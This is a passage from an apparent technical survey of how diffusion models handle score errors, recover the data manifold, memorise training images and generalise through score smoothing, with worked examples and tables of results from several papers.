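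Li and colleagues ran a second test without a trained network, so they knew the error exactly. The data lay on the unit circle and were about 3,000 times as dense at the left end as at the right. Li and colleagues added an error to the exact score that pulls towards the right end and does not depend on σ. On the circle, this error changes the log-density from −4 cos θ to −2 cos² θ, up to a constant. At low noise, the corrupted score therefore corresponds to data that are densest at the top and bottom and equally rare at the left and right ends. Reverse diffusion with this score produced samples far from the true distribution, while the tempered method again gave an even spread. Both tests agree with the theorem, but they used curves in the plane, and Li and colleagues judged the results from plots.

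They also tried the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a latent diffusion model that generates images from text. One baseline was an ordinary stochastic sampler. The other added Langevin steps after each ordinary step, and the tempered method modified only the Langevin steps. They generated 512 images per setting for each of three prompts and compared them using CLIP, a network that places images and text in a common feature space. The images should be similar to the prompt and, if they are diverse, dissimilar to each other.

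| Sampler | Furniture: prompt / images | Car: prompt / images | Architecture: prompt / images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.56 / 80.78 | 26.23 / 87.30 | 27.36 / 81.53 |
| With Langevin steps | 29.40 / 81.24 | 26.30 / 87.20 | 27.13 / 81.03 |
| With tempered steps | 30.20 / 80.76 | 26.62 / 87.14 | 27.32 / 80.76 |

The tempered method differs from the baselines by at most 0.8 points, and the ordinary sampler is slightly ahead on the architecture prompt. The tempered method also had an extra setting to tune, α, but with α fixed at 1 it still beat ordinary Langevin steps on prompt similarity in all 15 combinations of prompt and number of steps, and on diversity in 14. The improvement is consistent but tiny, and Li and colleagues report no margins of error. Neither measure shows how far the images are from a manifold or how evenly they cover it, so the experiment provides little evidence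 about whether the theory explains the improvement.

### How errors accumulate along the sampling path

An error is easiest to follow through sampling when the dataset is a single point x₀. The score is then −(x − x₀)/t, and there are no frequencies to learn, so any lasting error is an error of position.

Suppose that the network's score is wrong by a constant c, and that the stochastic sampler lowers the noise variance from T to t. During a small step Δt at variance t′, the error pushes the sample by c·Δt. Every later step moves the sample part of the way back to x₀, and together they shrink this push by a factor t/t′. Adding up all the pushes gives an average displacement of

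t · c · log(T/t),

which vanishes as t goes to 0. If the error is c/t′ instead, so that it grows as fast as the score itself, the sum is c(1 − t/T). This tends to c, and the sample ends up in the wrong place. Between these two cases, an error of c/t′^γ with γ between 0 and 1 leaves about c·t^(1−γ)/γ, which also vanishes.

The probability flow takes steps half as large, so each push is half as big, but it shrinks only by a factor of √(t/t′). The table shows the displacement for both samplers with T = 1 and c = 1.

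| Final variance t | Noise remaining (√t) | Constant error, stochastic | Constant error, probability flow | Error 1/t, stochastic | Error 1/t, probability flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0009 | 0.0099 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

With a constant error, the displacement is smaller than the noise that remains in the sample anyway, though in the probability flow only just.

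Nothing corrects the error along the manifold. If the data lie evenly along a line, the true score has no component along it. A constant error c in that direction then shifts the stochastic sampler's output by c(T − t), which is close to 1 in the example, while an error of the same size across the line shifts it by 0.0009.

Alieva, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Support recovery of diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis*, followed the error in the learned score along the whole sampling path for any smooth, closed manifold with a data density that is bounded and nowhere zero. They prove that samples from the usual stochastic sampler, with infinitely small steps, reach the manifold exactly from any starting point if the error is always less than half the size of the true score. The distance to the manifold shrinks as √t, up to a logarithmic factor, which is nearly the best possible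 rate even for a single data point.

Alieva and colleagues also cover samplers that take few steps, as practical ones do, provided that each step lowers the noise variance by the same ratio. Any relative error in the score below 100% is then small enough. Suppose that each step lowers the variance by 20%. Near the manifold, the exact score would move the sample 20% of the way back to it. A score with a relative error of 50% would still move it at least 10% of the way, ignoring the fresh noise.

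The argument is harder far from the manifold because some points there have no unique nearest point on the manifold. At high noise, the score pulls every sample towards the average of the data. For the circle, that average is the centre, which is equally close to every point on the circle. Alieva and colleagues therefore had to bound the probability that a sample lands near a point with no unique nearest point. Their bound relies on the fresh noise that the sampler adds, so the proof does not extend to the probability flow, which adds none.

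Their condition allows more error where the score is larger. The true score is zero slightly inside the evenly covered circle, so the network must match it exactly there. The constant error in the one-point example violates the condition at x₀, where the score is also zero, although that error was harmless. The theorem of Li and colleagues allows such errors but does not track them along the path, so neither result implies the other.

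### The directions most sensitive to error

Chandramoorthy and de Clercq (2025), in *When and how can inexact generative models still sample from the data manifold*, describe the contrast between the two directions for any model that generates step by step. They treat sampling as a sequence of maps and ask how a tiny displacement at an early step changes the final sample. Some displacements grow or persist, while others die out. The directions in which displacements persist most at the end of sampling are the leading *Lyapunov vectors*, a concept from dynamical systems. If the first k of these vectors are tangent to the manifold, errors mostly move samples along it.

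In the example of the line, with T = 1 and t = 0.0001, the stochastic sampler leaves a tangent displacement unchanged and shrinks a normal one 10,000-fold, so the leading Lyapunov vector points along the line. Chandramoorthy and de Clercq prove that this alignment with the manifold occurs more generally under several conditions. Near the end of sampling, the sampler must pull samples strongly toward the manifold, and movement across the manifold must hardly affect movement along it. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

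They also derive a formula for how a tiny error in the learned field changes the density of the samples. The change at each point is proportional to the density already there, so to first order it is zero wherever the data have no density. This does not rule out samples leaking into those regions when the error is of ordinary size. For example, if data fill a disc, with a density that falls smoothly to zero at the edge, an error that moves the whole disc sideways by 0.1 puts some samples outside the original disc, even though the rate of change of the density at the start of the move is zero at every point outside.

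The experiments used larger errors. In the first, the data lay along two interlocking crescents in the plane, a standard test called *two moons*. Chandramoorthy and de Clercq computed the score numerically and added a large fixed error at every step. The samples shifted along the crescents but barely left them, and the leading Lyapunov vectors were nearly tangent to the crescents.

They trained a diffusion model on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Moving a generated digit along its first Lyapunov vector produced another recognisable digit, whereas moving it along the hundredth produced visible artefacts. The sensitivities drop slightly after about the twentieth vector, so they estimate the intrinsic dimension at about 20. That is much closer to the neighbour estimates of 7 to 13 than to the 152 that Stanczuk and colleagues obtained from score vectors. But the drop is small and the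 sensitivities decline smoothly after it, so this is weak evidence for the lower figure.

One experiment on CIFAR-10 added an error of 0.1 to a pretrained model's score at every step. The images looked no different, and their likelihood stayed at about 3.7 bits per dimension even with errors of up to 1. This is a mild test at low noise, because the score has a typical size of 1/σ in each coordinate, so at σ = 0.01 an error of 1 is about 1%. The images' distance from the manifold also can't be measured, because the manifold of photographs isn't known.

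On the two moons, flow matching models were less robust to errors than diffusion models, and their leading Lyapunov vectors were less well aligned with the crescents. Diffusion models were equally robust when sampled deterministically, so sampling noise does not explain the difference. However, the flow models used small trained networks, while the diffusion model used numerically computed scores, so the difference could be due to the kind of model, the quality of its learned field, or both. In the one-point example, an exact flow matching velocity also returns samples to x₀ after a constant error.

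### Circulation within the manifold

A true score is the gradient of a log-density, so it is *conservative*, meaning that its integral around any closed loop is zero. Ordinary diffusion training doesn't force the network's output to be conservative. For example, a field that pushes samples steadily anticlockwise around the circle is not the gradient of any function. Adding this field to the score leaves the distribution of samples unchanged if the data are spread evenly around the circle, but generally changes it if they are not.

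In *Score-based generative models learn manifold-like structures with constrained mixing*, Wenliang and Moran (2023) looked for such behaviour in a diffusion model trained on MNIST. Around each generated image they computed the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the score changes with small changes in the image. A singular value decomposition of this matrix pairs each direction of change in the image with a direction of change in the score. For a conservative field, the two directions in each pair lie along the same line.

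In tests on 128 images at five noise levels from 0.039 to 0.77, the pairs of singular vectors with the largest singular values behaved as expected. Moving the image in one of these directions changed the score in almost exactly the opposite direction, as a pull back to a surface would. These directions consisted mainly of fine speckle in the background, which makes a digit look less real. The pairs with small singular values, which correspond to changes along the manifold, were misaligned. In one case, changing the outline of a 5 changed the score in a pattern that resembled a 6. Even so, the image changes and score changes in these misaligned pairs spanned largely the same subspace, so the irregular part of the field kept samples close to the manifold.

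Wenliang and Moran call this *constrained mixing* and speculate that it helps samples move between classes of digit at high noise. The finding fits the expansion, because the network departs from a proper score mainly in the tangent directions, where the training signal is weakest. But Wenliang and Moran tested only one model on one simple dataset, and did not measure whether the circulation distorts how often each digit appears.

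### Stopping early and training on a finite set

The theorems describe the limit as the noise goes to zero, but samplers stop slightly before that. Chandramoorthy and de Clercq attribute the faint noise typical of generated images to this early stop. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 per coordinate is invisible in any one pixel, but over 3,042 normal directions it adds up to a distance of about 0.11 from the manifold. A final step that replaces the sample with the network's estimate of the clean image removes most of this noise. By Huang and colleagues' bound, a score error of 100 at that noise level would shift the estimate by only 0.0004, apart from a curvature effect that is also of order σ².

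A more serious gap is that the expansion and both support theorems use the score of the true distribution, but the network trains on a finite set of points. The same expansion applies to the training set, treated as a manifold of dimension 0, with the distance to the nearest training point replacing the distance to the true manifold. In the example with four training points on the circle, the empirical score at 30 degrees had size 52 when t was 0.01, which is almost exactly the distance to the nearest training point, 0.52, divided by t. The empirical score differs from the true score by an amount of order 1/σ², just more than the theorem of Li and colleagues allows. Yet a sampler that follows the empirical score still ends on the circle, because the training points lie there.

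The empirical score points toward the data manifold when the noise is large compared with the spacing between training points, and toward individual training points when the noise is small. With 10,000 points, the spacing is about 0.0001 on a curve and 0.74 on a 30-dimensional manifold, ignoring constants. At σ = 0.01, the score therefore points toward the curve as a whole, but on the 30-dimensional manifold it points toward individual training points.

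## Why learning a support exactly can mean memorising the training set

A finite training set is a manifold of dimension 0. A theorem on when a sampler recovers the support of its target therefore applies to the training set as well as to the true data. Recovering the support of the true data guarantees valid samples, but recovering the support of the training set means copying it. Pidstrigach (2022) worked out both cases in *Score-Based Generative Models Detect Manifolds*.

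### Errors that leave the support unchanged

Pidstrigach considers a stochastic sampler that starts from a Gaussian instead of the fully noised data and uses a network's estimate of the score instead of the exact score. The target can be any distribution in a bounded region, including one on a thin surface or isolated points.

If the score is exact, the sampler ends on the target's support from almost every starting point, so a wrong starting distribution cannot change the support. It only changes how often the sampler takes each path. Pidstrigach also proved that the KL divergence between the samples and the target is no larger than the divergence between the starting distribution used and the correct one. This bound is small when sampling starts at a high enough noise level. Suppose it starts at a standard deviation of 80, as in the sampler of Karras and colleagues, and the starting Gaussian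 is wrong only in its mean, by 0.5 in each of 3,072 coordinates. The bound is then 0.06 nats.

An error in the score acts at every step. In a step of size Δt, the sampler moves the point by Δt times the score and adds fresh noise. If the score is wrong by a vector e, the point moves an extra Δt·e. The exact sampler could have made the same move with a slightly different draw of noise, so the error changes only how probable the move is. On average it changes the move's log-probability by ½Δt‖e‖². Over a whole path these changes add up to half the integral of ‖e‖², and Pidstrigach's condition is that

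the average over sampling paths of exp(½ ∫ ‖e‖² dt) is finite.

If the condition holds, the sampled distribution and the target give probability 0 to the same sets, so they have the same support. A few rare paths with large errors can make the average infinite because of the exponential, even if the typical error is small. A bounded error always satisfies the condition, however large the bound. The argument relies on the fresh noise, so it does not cover the probability flow.

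Pidstrigach illustrated the theorem with data spread evenly around the unit circle. The sampler started from a Gaussian centred at (1.5, 0) and followed the exact score plus a constant downward error of length 1. Its samples still lay on the circle but were concentrated at the lower right.

When the target is the true distribution, a sampler that meets the condition produces no invalid samples and gives every arc of the circle some probability. That probability can be arbitrarily small, so the theorem does not guarantee coverage as Shen and colleagues define it, which requires a fixed fraction of the true probability.

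### The same theorem for the training set

Training moves the network towards the empirical score, whose target is the training set. If the network's score differs from the empirical score by a bounded amount, the sampler outputs only training points, though not necessarily equally often. Pidstrigach repeated the circle experiment with nine evenly spaced training points. The sampler produced only those nine points, although the wrong start and the constant error changed how often each one came up.

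A diffusion model that generates new samples must therefore have an unbounded error relative to the empirical score as the noise goes to 0. The network can still have a low training loss despite this error. Suppose it has learned the exact score of data spread evenly along a flat k-dimensional manifold, and consider a training point with so little noise added that the other training points have a negligible effect on the empirical score. The network's score and the empirical score agree in directions perpendicular to the manifold. Along the manifold, the network's score is zero, while the empirical score points back towards the training point with an average squared length of k/t.

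Adding up k/t over all noise levels from t to a fixed level t₁ gives k log(t₁/t), which grows without limit as t shrinks. The condition therefore fails, as it must for a model that has learned the true manifold. But the training loss measures the squared error in the clean point, and that error is t times the error in the score, so the disagreement adds only kt to the loss. With k = 30 and σ = 0.01 this is 0.003, or about 1% of the noise's squared length in a 32 by 32 colour image. Near a training point, memorising lowers the loss by only this much compared with learning the manifold.

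However, an unbounded error does not guarantee new samples. In the previous section's one-point example, an error of c/t^γ satisfies Pidstrigach's condition only if γ is below ½, but the sample ends on the training point for every γ below 1. Even when an error does produce new samples, they can lie off the true manifold.

### Constant and growing errors on CIFAR-10

The noised CIFAR-10 training set is a mixture of 50,000 Gaussians, one for each image, so Pidstrigach could compute the empirical score exactly. The paper then added 1 to each of the score's 3,072 coordinates at every noise level, which gives an error vector of length 55. The samples were still near-copies, about 0.07 from the nearest training image. Spread evenly over the coordinates, that distance is about 0.001 each, less than the step between adjacent pixel levels. This large constant error produced no new images, but it changed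 how often different images appeared. Adding 1 made mostly white images more common, and subtracting 1 made mostly black ones more common.

Pidstrigach then compared the exact empirical score with a network that Song and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10. Averaged over 1,000 runs with each, the distance to the nearest training image fell to 0 with the empirical score but stayed above 0 with the network. Along the network's sampling paths, the difference between the two scores was very small at first and rose steeply near the end. The estimated average in Pidstrigach's condition also rose steeply for the network, but not for a constant error of ½ per coordinate.

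These results agree with the theorem, but they show only a trend towards an unbounded error. No simulation can show that an average is infinite, and this average is hard to estimate because a few extreme paths can dominate it, as Pidstrigach notes for the closely related path weights. Real samplers also stop at a small positive noise level, where the error is still finite.

### Memorisation as a loss of dimension

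Image generators sometimes reproduce the layout of a training picture but vary its colours or textures. Near that picture, the model's output can still vary in some directions, so its support is not just the training set, and the varied copies can be far from the original in pixel distance. To cover such cases, Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, proposed the *manifold memorisation hypothesis*, which holds that a model memorises around a point when its learned manifold contains the point but has too few dimensions there.

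The hypothesis distinguishes two kinds of memorisation by comparing the model's local dimension with that of the true data. In *overfitting-driven* memorisation, the model's dimension is lower than the data's. An exact copy has dimension 0, while a copied layout with varying colours has a few dimensions where the data have many. In *data-driven* memorisation, the two dimensions are equally low, and the model reproduces an image because the data distribution also repeats it. More training data or a better model can reduce overfitting-driven memorisation. Reducing the data-driven kind calls for changing the data, and comparing training and test likelihoods cannot detect it.

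Ross and colleagues demonstrated both kinds of memorisation with a diffusion model trained on 100 points. Some points were copies of the centre of a circle, and the rest lay around the circle, with one far from the others by chance. The model produced near-copies of this isolated point. Its estimated dimension there was about 0, but the true dimension is 1, so this memorisation was overfitting-driven. The model also reproduced the centre, but this was not an error because the true dimension there is 0.

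The framework explains why duplicated training images are often memorised. Ross and colleagues prove that exact duplicates can recur in independent draws only if the distribution gives a single point positive probability, which makes the local dimension at that point 0. A perfect model of that distribution must also reproduce the point. A text prompt has a similar effect because it restricts the possible images, which can lower the local dimension but never raise it. For example, a prompt with the title of a famous artwork leaves few ways for the image to vary, even if the model has learned the right distribution.

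Calling duplicates data-driven assumes that the true distribution is the one the training set came from, duplicates included. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) rejects this assumption and treats duplication as a sampling bias. If a photograph appears 1,000 times in a web collection because many sites reposted it, a model that often reproduces it accurately reflects the collection but not photographs in general. Whether the model has generalised depends on which of the two it was meant to learn.

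### Local dimension as a test for copying

Ross and colleagues generated 50,000 CIFAR-10 images each with a pretrained diffusion model and a pretrained adversarial network. They used two measures of similarity to find possible copies, then sorted these by hand into exact copies, partial copies and new images. The models' estimated dimensions were generally lower at the copies than at the new images. The training images behind exact copies also had a low estimated dimension in the data, so they classed this copying as data-driven. For partial copies, the data's estimated dimension was about as high as for other images but the diffusion model's was lower, which indicates overfitting.

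A low dimension does not fully separate memorised images from others, because a plain picture has a low dimension whether or not the model has memorised it. The hypothesis requires comparing the model's dimension with the data's, which is difficult at scale. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, Ross and colleagues compared 86 training images that the model is known to reproduce with 4,251 others. The model's estimated dimension was lower for the 86, but no available method could estimate the data's own dimension at this size, so they could not tell which kind of memorisation was involved. Guth and colleagues found local dimensions from near 0 to nearly 4,096 among ordinary photographs, so a low dimension alone is weak evidence of copying.

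The best detector in this test was an older one that measures how strongly the prompt changes the score. It needs the image's caption, whereas the dimension estimate can work without one. Ross and colleagues also used dimension to find the words in a prompt that contribute most to copying, then had a language model rephrase them. This reduced the outputs' similarity to the training images, but by no more than choosing the words with the older measure did. When they instead optimised the prompt directly for high dimension, the model could produce chaotic textures, so a high local dimension doesn't guarantee a valid image.

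### The noise level at which samples collapse

A sampler that follows the empirical score settles on one training point once the noise falls to a certain level. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Diffusion under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Achilli, Ambrogioni and colleagues, 2025) calculates this level for the *hidden manifold model*, in which each data point starts as k independent Gaussian numbers. A random matrix spreads these numbers over D coordinates, and a fixed function may then bend the result into a curved surface. The calculation assumes that k, D and log n are all large, where n is the number of training points.

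The simplest case is a flat manifold along which the data have variance v in every tangent direction. Take a training point and add noise of variance t. In the empirical score at the noisy point, the original training point has some weight, and all the others together have about n(1 + v/t)^(−k/2) times as much. At high noise the others dominate, and the score points towards the manifold as a whole. As t falls, their share shrinks until the original point has as much weight as all the others together, which happens at

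t = v / (n^(2/k) − 1).

Achilli and colleagues call this the *collapse time*. Below it, a typical sample stays near one training point for the rest of sampling. The training points become attractors earlier, at the *onset time*, but typical samples are still too far away to be affected. With only two training points, at −1 and 1, the noised density splits into two peaks when t falls below 1.

The table shows the noise's standard deviation at collapse, as a multiple of the data's standard deviation in each tangent direction.

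| Training points | k = 10 | k = 30 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 1.09 | 2.2 |
| 1 million | 0.26 | 0.81 | 1.8 |
| 1 billion | 0.13 | 0.58 | 1.4 |

Once v is fixed, only the intrinsic dimension k matters. Achilli and colleagues conclude that low-dimensional structure avoids the curse of dimensionality, because the number of points needed no longer grows exponentially with D. But it still grows exponentially with k. Postponing collapse until the noise is 1% of the data's spread takes about 10^(2k) points, which is 10²⁰ for k = 10 and 10⁶⁰ for k = 30. No image dataset is close to either size. A low intrinsic dimension therefore cannot by itself explain why diffusion models produce new images, because a sampler that followed the empirical score would still collapse.

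*Statistical Physics of Generative Diffusion* (Achilli, 2026) asks how many training points a sampler needs to find the data manifold before it collapses onto individual training points. The manifold counts as found once the score's resistance to movement along it is only a small fraction ε of its resistance to movement off it. When the manifold's dimension k is much smaller than the dimension D of the surrounding space, finding it before collapse requires at least about ε^(−k/2) training points, or 10^k if ε = 0.01.

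Achilli and colleagues also looked for the noise level at which the noised training set best matches the true distribution. To their surprise, the best match always comes after collapse. They measured the match by KL divergence, which here amounts to the average log-density that the noised training set gives to fresh draws. After collapse, only the nearest training point matters. If it is at distance d, the log-density at a fresh draw is, up to a constant,

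−d²/(2t) − ½D log t,

which is highest at t = d²/D. The noise then moves a training point by a total distance of about d, which is as far as a fresh draw lies from its nearest training point. However, only a fraction k/D of the squared displacement is along the manifold. For 32 by 32 colour images with k = 30, that is 1%, and the rest takes the sample off the manifold. The best match in this sense is thus a noisy copy. It passes a test based on distance to the training set, but it is not a new sample from the true distribution.

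### Which directions a model loses first

In the collapse formula, the noise level is proportional to v, the variance along the manifold. This suggests that when the variance differs between directions, those with the most variance collapse first. Training points are further apart along these directions, so the noise stops filling the gaps between them sooner.

*Losing dimensions* tested this on a flat seven-dimensional manifold in 30 dimensions, with variance 1 in two directions and 0.3 in the other five. At high noise, a trained network's score left only the two wide directions free, and at lower noise it left all seven free. With a large training set, all seven stayed free as the noise fell further, but with a smaller one, the two wide directions were lost. With the smallest, all seven were never free at once. The exact empirical score lost its directions in the same order. A model can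 therefore memorise the most prominent features of its data while the finer ones still vary, which fits the copied layouts described by Ross and colleagues.

The same paper measured dimension in networks trained on subsets of five image collections. At a fixed low noise level, the estimates were stable for training sets of about 10,000 images, fell gradually as the sets shrank from 10,000 to 1,000, and were close to 0 for smaller sets. Between those two sizes, the generated church photographs and CIFAR-10 images looked foggy and washed out, but generated faces did not clearly show this effect. The gradual decline suggests that the networks lost directions a few at a time. The seven-dimensional example is stronger evidence because we can identify which directions were lost.

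### How long a network takes to memorise

The collapse time applies to a sampler that already has the empirical score. A network starts far from that score and may take a long time to approach it. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured how long this takes in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*. They trained networks of about 4 million parameters on 128 to 32,768 greyscale images of faces, each 32 by 32 pixels. During training they tracked the Fréchet inception distance and the share of generated images that counted as copies under the one-third rule.

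Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. The network started copying training images after about 300 steps per image in the set, which is about 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and nearly 10 million for 32,768. With more than about 330 images, there is therefore a period when the network generates good images before it starts copying, and this period grows linearly with the size of the training set.

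The larger sets take longer to memorise even when the network sees each image just as often. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this by using all the training images in every step, and the time to memorise was still proportional to the number of images. They attribute the delay to the shape of the empirical score. At low noise, it has a smooth part close to the true score and an irregular part that depends on the individual training points, and networks learn smooth functions faster than irregular ones.

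Doubling the network's width halved both the time to good images and the time to copying, so the training-set size at which the two times coincide hardly changed. A network with too few parameters to represent the empirical score of a large training set does not memorise, however long it trains. Bonnaire and colleagues tested only networks of 1 to 16 million parameters, so the range in which each mechanism matters is uncertain for much larger models. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum on the faces, whereas most diffusion models are trained with the Adam optimiser. On synthetic data, Adam produced the same two stages in far fewer steps.

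These results imply that the minimum number of training images needed to avoid copying depends on how long the model trains. Dodson and colleagues found no copies after training on 50,000 images, but longer training could produce some. Samples can also depend on the training set without being copies. In Bonnaire and colleagues' runs, the training and held-out losses diverged before the first copies appeared. Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that samples can drift towards the training images even earlier.

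Bonnaire and colleagues also derived the two stages mathematically, for a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. Gradient descent learns different components of the score at different speeds. The fast components lower the training and held-out losses together, at a rate that does not depend on the number of examples. The slow components fit the individual training points, which takes time proportional to the number of examples when the parameters far outnumber the examples. The data in this model are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, so they do not lie near any low-dimensional surface. Delayed memorisation therefore does not require a data manifold, which counts against the idea that models avoid copying only because they have learned one.

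### New samples and the right support

A sample's distance from the true manifold is a poor guide to whether the sample is new. Suppose three models are trained on the four compass points of the unit circle, and the circle is the true manifold. The first model has a bounded error relative to the empirical score, so it returns only the four training points, which are all on the circle. The second has learned the ellipse a² + ½ab + b² = 1, which also passes through the four points. Nearly all its samples are new, but they are up to 0.15 away from the circle. The third has learned the circle itself, so its samples are both new and on the circle.

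Distance from the circle does not distinguish the model that copies from the one that has learned the circle. Distance from the training points does, but it does not distinguish the circle from the ellipse. Neither does local dimension, which is 0 for the model that copies and 1 for the other two. To show that a model has produced new and valid samples, we therefore need to measure their distance from the true manifold, as well as either their distance from the training points or the model's local dimension.

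## How a model fills the space between training points

The empirical score leads a sampler back to the training points. A model that has learned the circle must therefore weaken the pull towards individual training points but keep the pull towards the circle. *Score smoothing* does roughly this by replacing the empirical score at each point with its average over a surrounding window. Chen uses it as a simplified model of trained networks, as do Farghly and colleagues.

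### Two training points

Suppose the training points are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). At a noisy point (x, y) with noise variance t, the empirical score has two parts:

- along the line through the training points, (tanh(x/t) − x)/t;
- across the line, −y/t.

The component perpendicular to the line is proportional to y, so its average over a symmetric window equals its value at the centre. Smoothing therefore leaves this component unchanged, and samples still end up on the line.

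The part along the line does change. When t is small, tanh(x/t) is close to −1 left of the centre and close to 1 right of it. Its average over a window that extends a distance w to either side is x/w, provided x lies between −w and w. The smoothed score there is

(1/w − 1) · x/t.

The table shows what this does to a noisy point at (0.4, 0.1) when t is 0.01.

| Half-width w | Score along the line | Score across the line | Where samples between the points go |
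|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 60 | −10 | to the nearer training point |
| 0.5 | 40 | −10 | to the nearer training point |
| 1 | 0 | −10 | they stay where they are |
| 2 | −20 | −10 | to the centre |

When the smoothing window has half-width 1, the score along the line is zero everywhere between the training points. Samples that reach this segment at higher noise stay where they are, so they fill it. A narrower window moves them back to the training points, while a wider one pulls every sample to the centre, even one that starts at a training point. Filling the segment is correct only if data belong there. If the two points come from separate clusters, the same smoothing produces invalid samples.

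The best half-width is half the gap, so one window cannot suit gaps of different sizes. If the training points lie at −1, 1 and 7 on the line, a half-width of 1 fills the first gap but moves samples in the second gap to its ends. A half-width of 3 fills most of the second gap but draws the first two points together. The samples stay on the line either way, but the window determines how often they land on each part of it.

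The window in Chen's smoothed score has half-width 1 − κ√t, for some constant κ, so it widens as the noise falls. Under the probability flow, a sample at x inside the window ends at x/(1 − κ√t). For example, with κ = 2 and t = 0.02, a sample at 0.4 ends at 0.56, which is a new point. Samples outside the window end exactly on a training point.

This version fits the training data much better than a fixed half-width of 1. At low noise, nearly all noised training points fall close to 1 or −1, so the training loss hardly measures errors elsewhere. With κ = 2, the mean squared error is about 0.6% of the score's mean square, compared with 50% for the fixed window. But this version produces few new samples. If sampling starts from the noised training set, a sample ends between the training points only if noise has carried it more than κ standard deviations towards the other point. For κ = 2 this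 happens 2.3% of the time, and the remaining samples are copies of training points. A model that fits this well at low noise can produce many new samples only if it already departs from the empirical score at higher noise.

Chen also compared the exact, smoothed and network-learned scores using four training points spaced evenly along a line in the plane. Samples started at t = 0.02 contracted onto the line at about the same rate with all three scores, but only the exact score also contracted them onto the training points. The network's samples spread along the line much like those from the smoothed score.

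### Where the smoothing comes from

In one dimension, penalising the weights of a two-layer network amounts to penalising the total change in slope of the function it computes. Chen proves that the smoothed score nearly minimises this total among functions with a small training error. For an error of 1%, the proof guarantees only that the total is at most 1.8 times the minimum. Chen's networks also smoothed the score when trained without an explicit penalty.

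Other parts of training can have a similar effect. *Taking a Big Step* (2025) proves that, at low enough noise, a large learning rate keeps a network from coming arbitrarily close to the empirical score. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that a network trained without the noise level as an input learns a smoother score. The network's architecture may also have this effect.

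Ruthotto and Treister (2026) also impose smoothness, but directly, in *Explicit Regularization for Flow Matching*. Like diffusion, flow matching has an exact minimiser that copies the training set. Near the end of sampling, this minimiser changes sharply when a training point moves slightly. Ruthotto and Treister penalise the second derivatives of the velocity. They compute the solution directly on a fine grid, so neither a network nor unfinished training can account for the result. On six test densities in one and two dimensions, the penalised flows generalised. Their errors were similar to or lower than those of well-tuned *kernel density estimates*, which add noise to the training points as the sampler Blur did.

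The test distributions had ordinary densities, so smoothing can produce good new samples even when the data do not lie on a thin manifold. Extending the method to images is difficult because the theory requires derivatives of an order greater than half the data's dimension, which is at least 1,537 for 32 by 32 colour images. Penalising the size of the velocity instead of its derivatives works less well, because the solution still approaches the one that copies the training data unless the penalty grows fast enough.

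### Averaging the log-density instead of the density

Farghly and colleagues explain why smoothing a score preserves geometry. The score is the gradient of the log-density, and if the smoothing window is the same everywhere, it doesn't matter whether we average before or after taking the gradient. Smoothing the score therefore averages the logarithm of the noised density, whereas a kernel density estimate averages the density itself.

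Suppose a window covers two places equally, one on the manifold with density 1 and one far off it with density 10⁻²⁰. The ordinary average is 0.5, but averaging the logarithms and exponentiating gives 10⁻¹⁰. A kernel density estimate uses the ordinary average, so it puts substantial probability wherever the window overlaps the manifold, whereas the log average stays tiny if much of the window lies far from it.

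If the manifold is flat, smoothing does not move samples off it. Every training point lies on the manifold, so a noisy point's squared distance to each of them includes the same term, its squared distance from the manifold. This term separates from the rest of the log-density, and averaging it over the window only adds a constant. Farghly and colleagues prove that smoothing in all directions gives the same distribution as smoothing only along the manifold. This holds for any number of training points and any window that is centred on the point and the same everywhere.

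This theorem describes the distribution that Langevin steps with the smoothed score would reach at the final noise level. A sampler that takes few such steps can produce a different distribution. In Chen's example with κ = 2, the smoothed log-density at t = 0.0001 is 100 lower at the centre than at the training points. The probability flow still leaves some samples between the points, but enough Langevin steps with the same smoothed score would return almost all of them to the training points.

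### Curved manifolds

On a curve, smoothing moves samples off the manifold, but only slightly if the window is narrow. Suppose the training points are dense around the unit circle, so that the log-density near it is about −(distance from the circle)²/2t. If the window is a Gaussian with standard deviation s, the smoothed log-density peaks at a radius of about 1 − s²/2. The samples settle about 0.005 inside the circle when s is 0.1 and about 0.05 when s is 0.3. A kernel density estimate of the same width would scatter them by about 0.1 and 0.3 respectively. Above s = 0.63, the ring disappears and the samples collapse to the centre.

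For smooth curved manifolds in general, Farghly and colleagues compare ordinary smoothing with smoothing along the manifold only. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they bound the divergence between the two resulting distributions by

(K / reach) · max(k + 1, N^(−1/k)/ε).

Here K is the typical change in distance from the manifold within the window, N is the number of training points and ε is the noise level at which sampling stops. The ratio of smoothing width to reach therefore controls the error. The result also requires that the distance from the manifold at every point in the window differ from the distance at the window's centre by at most 1/96 of the reach.

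These conditions are hard to meet in high dimension. For a Gaussian window with standard deviation s in each coordinate, K is about s√(D − k), which is 55s for 32 by 32 colour images with k = 30. So s must be less than about 1/5,300 of the reach. With 50,000 training images and ε = 0.0001, the second term in the maximum is about 7,000, so the bound is small only if K is far below 1/7,000 of the reach. For a curve with 10,000 training points, the maximum is only 2.

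Farghly and colleagues also prove that the smoothed samples stay concentrated near the manifold and that smoothing raises the density between training points. They do not bound the distance from the true distribution, but they measured the average negative log-likelihood of 1,000 points on a true circle as they widened the smoothing window. This error first fell, because the samples spread out from the training points, and then rose, because too much smoothing distorted the circle.

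Networks can also cut across a curve between training points. When Chen trained small networks on evenly spaced points on the unit circle, their samples formed nearly straight lines between neighbouring points, making a regular polygon. The middle of each side of a perfect polygon is 0.076 inside the circle with 8 training points and 0.019 inside with 16. In further tests on curved two-dimensional surfaces in up to 20 dimensions, the networks' samples again filled gaps along the surface.

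### Tests on images

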